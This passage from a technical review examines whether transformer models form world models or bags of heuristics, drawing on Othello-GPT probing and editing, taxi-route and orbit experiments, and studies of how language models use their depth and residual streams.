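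NextLat solved close to 100% of path-star graphs in all three sizes tested, including those with seven arms. The table also gives results for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using arithmetic, and for language models with 1.3 billion parameters. "Multi-token" models learn to predict several tokens ahead, and the horizon is the number of extra steps used in training.

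| Test | Next token only | Multi-token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, horizon 1 | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| Countdown, horizon 8 | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Language tasks, average accuracy, horizon 2 | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |
| Perplexity on web text, horizon 2 (lower is better) | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

A two-layer transformer and the extra network were trained together on a task similar to the shell game, using sequences of 12 rearrangements. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but the extra network, running by itself after the first token, was over 95% accurate on sequences of 36. It works as a recurrent network, so a fixed number of layers doesn't limit it.

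Ordinary next-token training therefore leaves a lot of room for improvement on puzzles that need planning or a running state. On ordinary language, the gain from NextLat is small and inconsistent, and next-token prediction gets slightly worse. Perhaps training on varied text already encourages much of what NextLat adds, or perhaps these language tests don't require it. Teoh and colleagues didn't study the structure of the representations, so their results don't show whether the belief states consist of general variables or many special cases.

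### Bags of heuristics

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the second possibility, a "bag of heuristics", in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. This is a large collection of narrow rules, each of which applies to a limited range of inputs. A single rule may be wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right answer. The phrase comes from a study of a model trained on the board game Othello.

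Mitchell compares a model that relies on many heuristics to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles. She contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system whose few parts can be used to answer many questions about the planets. She suspects that people form abstractions because their memory and processing speed are limited, whereas a large network has room for an enormous number of rules. She adds that people probably use heuristics too, and that current language models are much less brittle than earlier networks.

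If a bag of heuristics gives the right answer for every possible input, no test of its answers can distinguish it from an abstraction. In practice it covers only some inputs, so one test is to try others. Mitchell suggests using a larger Othello board, and Kumar and colleagues cite work in which language models did much worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. But most people would do worse in base 9 too, so a model that fails this way may have learned the rule but had little practice with it.

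Changing a network's internals is a more direct test. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as when two representations match on all observed data but respond differently to interventions. Suppose a model can answer 20 kinds of question about the Colosseum's location. If it stores the city in one variable, changing that variable from "Rome" to "Paris" should change its answers about the language, pre-euro currency and river together. If it has a separate rule for each question, a researcher would have to change the rules one at a time. In a real model, changing the city might change only 12 of the 20 answers, which would make the difference between heuristics and abstractions a matter of degree.

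How the rules combine also matters more than how many there are. Kumar and colleagues mention that a Claude model adds 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule that puts the sum around 92. Combined with a rule that the last digit must be 5, this gives exactly 95. Many narrow rules can also compute a single variable that the rest of the network uses for everything, in which case the model contains both a bag of heuristics and an abstraction.

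## Tests on games, maps and orbits where the true state is known

In a board game, a street grid or a solar system, researchers can compute the correct state at every step and compare it with the model's activations and behaviour.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can affect squares far from the new disc.

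In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "D3, E3", with no board, rules or colours. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second model was trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games that did open with C5 was only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

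They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at best, against 27.6% for the same layer of an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, against 26.2% for the untrained network. If this more flexible probe were working out the board from the moves by itself, it would have done well on the untrained network too.

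To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that can't arise in legal play, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorizing which moves go with familiar positions wouldn't cover such boards.

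### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board when it classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. This probe was right 99.6% of the time in the best layer, compared with 75% for a linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty. The earlier linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict the wrong variable, not because the board had a complicated form inside the network.

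The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't always convert one into the other. Let $m$ be +1 for my disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when

$$m \times t = +1$$

The four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are the corners of a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners, so no straight line separates black from white. A small nonlinear network can multiply $m$ and $t$.

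The linear form also made editing simpler. Instead of many steps of gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, and removing a disc left 0.02.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the "mine" and "yours" probe succeeds even on a one-layer model. But if each square has its own probe, the model could still represent "mine" in 64 unrelated ways. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes each direction as a combination of one vector for the square and one for its contents. The same vector for "mine" is therefore used across the whole board, which is closer to an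 abstraction than a list of separate facts about squares.

However, the model doesn't always need its internal board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a simpler cue may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions as expected, with 0.11 errors per case, so the model seems to use both the simpler cue and the board.

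### How the model computes the board

The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes many local rules that each update a few squares. According to one rule, if the last move was A4 and discs occupy B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who just moved. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 holds the other player's disc, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

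The model uses other rules to work out the legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers looked in three of the middle layers and, for about three quarters of these patterns, found a single neuron that detected the pattern almost without error. Their best guess was that the model relies on a collection of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a succinct algorithm.

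Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree to each neuron, with at most four yes-or-no questions about the board on each path. In the layer they numbered 5, the trees explained at least 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees hardly affected the model's accuracy, but removing them greatly reduced it.

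Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the probability of the move to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most cases other parts of the network could still support the move. They also mention circuits that track flipped discs over time and don't follow simple rules.

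The best reply to the heuristics interpretation is in the readers' comments on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One reader compares the model to a fast parallel circuit for adding numbers. Each gate does a small local check that doesn't look like addition, but the whole circuit follows an exact rule. In another comment, a reader points out that the obvious method for Othello updates the board after every move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the model has only eight layers. A layer can't use the board it has computed for an earlier move to work out the board for the current one. Any solution that fits into eight layers will probably look like many checks done at once.

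The reply is testable, because a parallel algorithm should have a short description that generates all its local checks. Nobody has found such a description for Othello-GPT, and a large set of imperfect rules better explains its rare illegal moves. But those rules produce a single representation of the board, which the network uses to choose among all 60 moves. The evidence from editing indicates that Othello-GPT contains an abstraction computed by heuristics.

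### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and his collaborators doubt that success on such tests means a model has learned the whole system. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan to build routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each text gives the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". They made three datasets:

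- 2.9 million shortest routes,
- 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic,
- 91 million random walks.

The model for the shortest routes has 89 million parameters, and each of the other two has 1.5 billion.

All three models nearly always predicted a legal next turn. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

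Checking that a model's predicted next tokens are legal is a weak test of whether it tracks the state of a game, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A model that ignores the game and gives every column the same probability is right in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart by their legal moves may require looking many moves ahead, until a column fills up in one but not the other.

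Their own metrics therefore compare whole continuations. Take two different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to them. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Let $\hat B$ be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The distinction metrics are

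$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{members of } B \text{ that the model accepts only after } s_1}{\text{members of } B}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{members of } \hat B \text{ that are legal only from } q_1}{\text{members of } \hat B}$$

The compression metric uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model makes an error whenever it accepts a continuation after only one of them. The test draws 30 continuations and counts the pair as a failure if it finds any errors.

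Finally, Vafa and colleagues tested the model with detours. At random points they replaced its turn with another legal one that still left a valid route to the destination, then checked whether the model got there.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
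| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

They also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes would require. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. Even the random-walk model's map included streets that crossed over others or left an intersection in a direction that didn't match their label. As a control, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random wrong turns don't explain the strange streets.

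### How much the taxi results prove

The models trained on shortest routes are weaker evidence against a learned map than they seem. A driver who always takes the shortest route never makes most of the legal turns. A model of such drivers should give those turns a probability near zero, however good its map is, but the distinction metric counts each rejected legal turn as a failure. Detours also put the model in situations that were almost absent from its training data. The failures show that these models are fragile, which matters for navigation, but the models may still have learned the streets.

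The random-walk model avoids this problem, and its results are mostly good. Its main weakness is its compression score of 0.50, but that metric is very strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 50 turns, and each turn had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below the threshold, about half the pairs would fail. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raises the score to 0.79, while distinction recall stays at 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reaches 0.99 but recall drops to 0.11, because almost any turn then counts as valid.

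An Othello-GPT model trained on random games also did well on the same metrics, scoring 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall. At least 96% of its games stayed legal when the experimenters replaced up to half of its moves. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and at most 5% of its games stayed legal when they replaced only 10% of its moves.

Training on varied, aimless sequences therefore seems to produce a more complete model of the rules than training on expert ones. Less data may explain part of the difference, since the championship model was trained on only about 112,000 games. But the taxi model with simulated traffic had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 31 million routes, and it did no better than the taxi model trained on a tenth as many routes.

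### Orbits without Newton

A model may also need its state for tasks other than the one it was trained on. Kepler could predict planets' positions accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's description didn't cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether what a transformer learns is more like Kepler's description or Newton's law.

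The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, with the planets' positions recorded at regular intervals, and totaled 20 billion tokens. Each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens, each standing for a small range of distance. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

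Their inductive bias probe tests how a trained model generalises from a small amount of new data. (An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.) In the version for Othello, the experimenters assign 0 or 1 to each board at random. They fine-tune the model on 100 labelled move lists, ask it to label others, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give two lists the same label whenever they lead to the same board. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label for list $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true board, the two scores are

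$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The orbit version uses numbers instead of labels. The true state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new task is to predict a simple function of it. After fine-tuning, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

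They then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different nonsensical formulas, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same program found Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method with direct access to the true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer uses separate heuristics for different subsets of the data.

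The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass doesn't explain the model's failure. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no method could work out $m_2$ in the force formula from these positions. But the fine-tuning data included two forces from every test system, which would be enough to set the scale. In a separate test on our solar system, the forces were rescaled so that the masses dropped out, and the predictions were still poor. Another model, trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, also failed to produce Newton's law.

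### What the probe found in Othello

The same study gives a less favourable picture of Othello models than earlier studies did. A pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while the same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Boards with the same legal moves were especially likely to get the same label. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model to output the board itself, its wrong boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. They suggest that the models recover only enough of the board to determine which moves are legal.

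This doesn't necessarily contradict the accurate probes. If a probe gets 99.6% of squares right and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on only 77% of boards. A low D-IB score is also weak evidence of a bad representation. Two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations even if the model encodes every square correctly, so a classifier trained on 100 examples will tend to give them the same label. The R-IB score is harder to explain away, because two move lists that lead to the same board should get the same label if the model uses only the board.

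Results were better on tasks with more natural labels. The pretrained transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% when it started from random weights. Pretraining also raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.5% at identifying which half of the board had more black discs. Pretraining on legal moves therefore taught the model something about the board that it could use for new tasks, although it didn't lead the model to naturally rely on the exact board when learning arbitrary labels.

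In a simpler world, where a walker moves along a line of five positions, the transformer scored lower on both measures than an LSTM, Mamba or Mamba-2. This fits the general pattern that recurrent layers learn state tracking more easily.

### Bringing the forces back

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of its training setup. In the original model, each of the 7,000 intervals starts with a random embedding vector, so neighbouring positions are unrelated until training connects them. They found that training had done this only roughly. The best linear map from embeddings to coordinates had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. A network needs accurate positions to compute accurate distances, and it needs those distances to compute forces.

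In small experiments on one-dimensional waves, the error of this map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of intervals. Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Longer vectors hardly helped beyond about eight numbers.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and trained the network to minimise squared error. Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked worse than tokens. This was probably because small errors build up as the model generates an orbit, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every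 amount of data they tried.

Even then, Newton's forces didn't fully appear until they shortened the context. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse:

| Positions in context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With only two, it has to work from the current motion. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives approximately

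$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM}{|r_t|^3}\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is now the planet's position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity.

The result is weaker than it looks because the formula can be rearranged to give the pull as a sum of three positions with fixed coefficients. A linear probe could therefore recover most of the force's direction and size along each axis from any network that represents the last two positions and its prediction for the next one, even if the network never computes a force as a separate step. Intervening on the supposed force could help settle whether the network computes one, but Liu and colleagues used only probes.

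Their orbits were also simpler, because every sun had the same mass and every sequence had the same time step. In the original data the suns' masses differ, and a model can't infer how strongly a sun pulls from two positions, so a context of two would be too short. They also didn't repeat the test that the original model had failed, fine-tuning on forces and looking for a single law.

Liu and colleagues have probably identified one cause of the failure, the poor map of positions. Their other result supports the sceptics on a different point, that the training objective didn't favour learning forces. The long-context model predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, and the experimenters had to hide most of the past to get a model that used forces. But an ellipse is also a compact description that applies to every orbit, and a network that has learned one isn't just using a bag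 of heuristics.

### Decoding, use and transfer

The experiments test whether a probe can decode the state, whether the model uses that state to make predictions, and whether the state helps on new tasks. A model that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

| Model | Decoding the state | Editing the state | Unfamiliar situations and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 99.6% of squares | Predictions change as expected | Survives replaced moves; good at comparing disc counts, weak on random labels |
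| Taxi, shortest routes | 91% of intersections | Not tested | Fails with detours |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% of intersections | Not tested | Mostly survives detours |
| Orbits, original | Positions only roughly, in the embeddings | Not tested | No single force law |
| Orbits, two positions | Force, almost exactly | Not tested | Not tested |

The Othello entries combine results from separately trained models. The shortest-route taxi model shows the sharpest contrast between probe accuracy and behavior. A linear probe located the car 91% of the time, but the model reached its destination on only 8% of trips with occasional detours. A probe result alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave outside its training data.

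These models aren't evidence of what frontier models can do, because the largest has only 1.5 billion parameters and each was trained on one narrow kind of sequence, with no text about streets or physics. Vafa and colleagues also tried the force task on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. Most of the predictions were poor, but they tested only five solar systems, gave ten forces for each, and didn't mention in the prompt that the numbers were forces.

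## Whether later layers build on earlier ones

The later layers of a large language model may build on the earlier ones. For example, earlier layers might find a landmark's city, and later layers might then find a fact about that city. If so, questions with more steps should need more layers, and a deeper model should use its extra layers to compute things that a shallower model does not.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested both predictions on Llama and Qwen models and found little support for either.

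### Skipping layers in Llama

Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B. They first compared the size of what each layer adds with the size of the residual stream it adds to:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}$$

This ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the network. It then drops sharply, especially for the attention layers, and recovers only in the last few layers.

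A small addition can still matter, so they also skipped layers one at a time and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the contributions of many later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's predictions about as much. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions, later positions hardly changed if the layer was in the second half, apart from a few layers near the top.

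The logit lens decodes an intermediate layer's output as if it came from the last layer. Starting at the same place, about the middle of the network, its five most likely tokens increasingly match the model's final five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers information and may build on its own earlier results, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token.

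The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 behave similarly, and so do the smaller Qwen 3 models, though less clearly. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers work largely independently of one another, and the model doesn't combine information from different positions until around layer 40. At that point, nearly everything the earlier layers computed becomes important.

These measurements come from ten maths word problems. For each pair of layers, the team recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts, so that they could detect layers needed only occasionally. But with only ten prompts, they could easily miss the effect of a layer that matters only for rare kinds of problem.

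### Harder questions, same layers

To compare easy and hard questions, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \sum_{\ell} \ell \, \frac{e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_\ell$ measures how much skipping layer $\ell$ affects later computation at later positions. If harder questions relied more on late layers, $d$ would rise with difficulty. It didn't rise with the number of facts that had to be chained together to answer a question in one dataset, or with the rated difficulty of maths problems in another. Each difficulty level had 20 examples.

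They also erased individual tokens by replacing the vector at one position and layer with an average vector. In an arithmetic problem, erasing any token before about the middle of the network changed the answer, while erasing one after that had little effect. If the model had worked through the problem in order, the numbers for later steps should have stayed important for longer. The pattern was less clear for a question with two linked facts.

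The depth score is an insensitive test of composition. A transformer can, in theory, double the number of links it has followed with each round of lookups, so a question with four links may need only one more round than a question with two. One extra round would be hard to see in an average over all the layers and only 20 questions. Also, if the text includes a worked solution, each new token may require only a short step, however hard the whole problem is.

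The test also measures whether depth varies with the question. A network could compose without varying its depth by running every question through the same stages, first identifying the landmark, then the city, then the fact about the city, even if some stages do little on easy questions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that models use extra layers on harder problems than against composition in general. Csordás and colleagues say they don't know how the models solve the harder problems without using more depth.

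### A stretched copy of a smaller model

To test the second prediction, the team trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, such as halfway up in both models. If the larger model had first repeated the smaller one's computation and then added more steps, the smaller model's top layers would have best matched the larger model's middle layers. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

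This evidence comes from only one pair of models. Both start from token embeddings and end with predictions of the next token, so their first and last layers were likely to correspond anyway. A map could also predict most of an activation and still miss a small new part that matters.

In a regression across 132 open models, deeper models nevertheless scored higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for the length of the vectors and the width of the feed-forward layers (p < 0.0001). The regression didn't control for the amount of training data, which could explain part of the relationship. If depth itself explains the rest, extra layers must help in some way, even if they don't compute anything new.

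### Three ways to use more layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three explanations for the benefit of depth:

- **Composition:** later layers build more abstract variables from the results of earlier ones.
- **Smooth refinement:** the layers follow a smooth path in small steps, and more steps follow it more accurately.
- **Averaging:** many similar layers each make a noisy estimate, and their errors partly cancel.

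Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia-410m, a small open language model. The first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, all the layers in between turn it by similar, much smaller angles. The other 0.4% hardly change in the middle layers, and those the team checked were the first tokens of documents. If later layers composed the results of earlier ones, the team would have expected many simple tokens to stop changing early while harder ones kept changing.

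In deeper Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth, which fits both refinement and averaging. But the directions of neighbouring steps are only weakly related. This favours averaging, because refinement along a smooth path should make each step point in nearly the same direction as the next.

An angle measures how much a layer changes a vector but not what the change means. Two layers could each turn every token's vector by 25 degrees while the first identifies cities and the second looks up their languages. Updates of similar size are therefore only indirect evidence against later layers building on earlier ones.

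Liu and colleagues then looked at the loss. They split the usual scaling formula into separate terms for width $m$, depth $\ell$ and training data $D$:

$$L = E + a\,m^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

They fitted it to about 200 data points reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments and got a depth exponent, $\beta$, of 1.2 ± 0.3. Doubling the number of layers would then remove 46% to 65% of the depth-dependent part of the loss. If the layers were averaging independent estimates, the exponent would be 1, because the mean of $\ell$ independent estimates has $1/\ell$ of the squared error of a single one.

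The exponent alone can't distinguish averaging from smooth refinement in an undertrained model, since either could give a value near 1. The team also trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer network. When the larger network followed a smooth path, the exponent was near 1 early on and rose to about 3 with enough training. The formula also assumes a power law in depth, and its seven constants allow other shapes.

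### Why layers might average

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) traces averaging to the softmax in attention. Peng, Liu and colleagues trained small attention networks on a task based on the second half of an induction head. The network receives a list of items with numerical labels and has to find the two items most similar to a new one and average their labels.

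Linear attention, which drops the softmax, stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the part of the error that depth could reduce fell roughly in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. This held for every data distribution tested. In one setting, the error that would remain with unlimited depth was about 1.3 with softmax attention and 23 with linear attention. The softmax lets a layer concentrate on the few relevant items, so each layer can produce a reasonable approximate solution to the whole task.

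The error of the full network then follows from the errors of its layers. If $A$ is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and $C$ is the average product of two different layers' errors, the mean of the $L$ predictions has an error of

$$R_L = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

For example, with $A = 5$ and $C = 1$, the error is 2 with four layers and 1.5 with eight. It can't fall below 1 however many layers there are, because mistakes that all the layers share don't cancel.

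The main experiment made averaging very likely by keeping the context items fixed from layer to layer. A layer couldn't improve the description of the items for the next layer to use, so the network couldn't build one lookup on another the way an ordinary induction head does. When Peng and colleagues relaxed this and other restrictions, they saw similar signs of inverse-depth scaling, but they don't claim that the mechanism operates in full language models. The experiment shows how softmax attention can make averaging useful, but it doesn't show that softmax attention stops layers from composing.

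### Is prediction the cause?

If next-token prediction itself leads models to underuse their later layers, changing how the layers are connected may not help much. Much of any text is hard to predict, and a model may need many layers to accurately estimate the probabilities of all the plausible next words.

Csordás and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems written as a question followed by an answer. The numbers in a question are unpredictable, but they determine the answer. The researchers trained transformers with 244 million parameters from scratch, some to predict both the question and the answer and others to predict only the answer. The models trained to predict only the answer used more of their layers on it. So did MoEUT, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, even when it also had to predict the question.

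Removing the loss on the question also raised accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems, from 41% to 48% for the ordinary transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT. Both the training task and the architecture therefore seem to matter, although the team judged the models' use of depth by looking at four examples.

All these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, so an ordinary transformer can learn to compute in stages. Fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic changed it only slightly, so brief extra training may not undo patterns learned from general text.

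Protein models, which use transformers to predict the amino acids in a protein, allow a broader comparison because many don't predict from left to right. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in hidden ones, and some use diffusion, which reconstructs a sequence from a corrupted version. In nearly all of them, skipping late layers had little effect on later computation, and this pattern was usually clearer in larger models. In ESM3, which also uses protein structure, the layers with the weakest effects were mostly early ones.

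Next-token prediction is therefore not necessary for the pattern. But all these models are transformers that predict missing tokens from context, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prediction in general from that of the architecture.

### How a growing stream weakens later layers

The most likely architectural cause of the weakness of late layers, which researchers call the curse of depth, is the residual stream. Most current models rescale a copy of the stream before each layer uses it, then add the layer's output to the original, which keeps growing. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there. After 10 layers the stream has a length of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and the next layer changes its direction by 18 degrees. After 79 layers the length is about 8.9, and the next layer changes its direction by 6 degrees.

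Later layers could compensate by producing larger outputs. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, discourages this. This dilution should be gradual, whereas in Llama the layers' relative contributions stay steady and then drop suddenly. The growing stream may contribute to the drop, but it doesn't explain why the drop happens in the middle of the network.

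In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in depth. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
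| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Going from 12 to 32 layers added only six effective layers and lowered perplexity by less than 2%. The counts are approximate, and the paper elsewhere gives the effective share of the 12-layer model as 75% rather than 100%. Still, the number of effective layers rises with depth, so the extra layers contribute, but inefficiently.

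### Attention across layers

If a fixed sum dilutes each layer's output, one remedy is to let later layers choose what they read. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a report from Moonshot AI, replaces the sum with an attention lookup over earlier layers. If $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, with the token embedding as $v_0$, the input to layer $\ell$ becomes

$$h_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} \alpha_{i \to \ell}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to \ell} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(w_\ell^T\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)$$

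RMSNorm rescales each output to a standard size, so a layer can't get more weight just by producing a larger vector. Each layer learns one query, $w_\ell$, which is the same for every token. The weights can still differ between tokens because the keys do. In an ordinary transformer every $\alpha$ would be 1, whereas here the weights sum to one and the stream can't keep growing. (Attention and feed-forward layers count separately in these formulas.)

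Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory. A version that uses less memory adds outputs in the usual way within each block of layers and uses attention only between blocks. According to Sebastian Raschka, the large experiments used about eight blocks, and the method added about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model.

The Kimi Team tested the block version on Moonshot's hybrid model Kimi Linear. It trained two copies on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary residuals and one with the new kind. jiufengblog's *Attention Residuals*, a summary of the report, gives these scores:

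| Test | Ordinary residuals | Attention residuals |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 59.1 | 62.2 |

GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the largest gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers. Across five smaller sizes, the ordinary design needed 1.25 times as much computation as the block version to reach the same loss. This corresponds to a small difference in loss, because loss falls very slowly with computation. The fitted curve for the version without blocks differs from the ordinary design's by only about 1.4% in loss, and the two curves have the same exponent, so they don't imply that the advantage will grow with scale.

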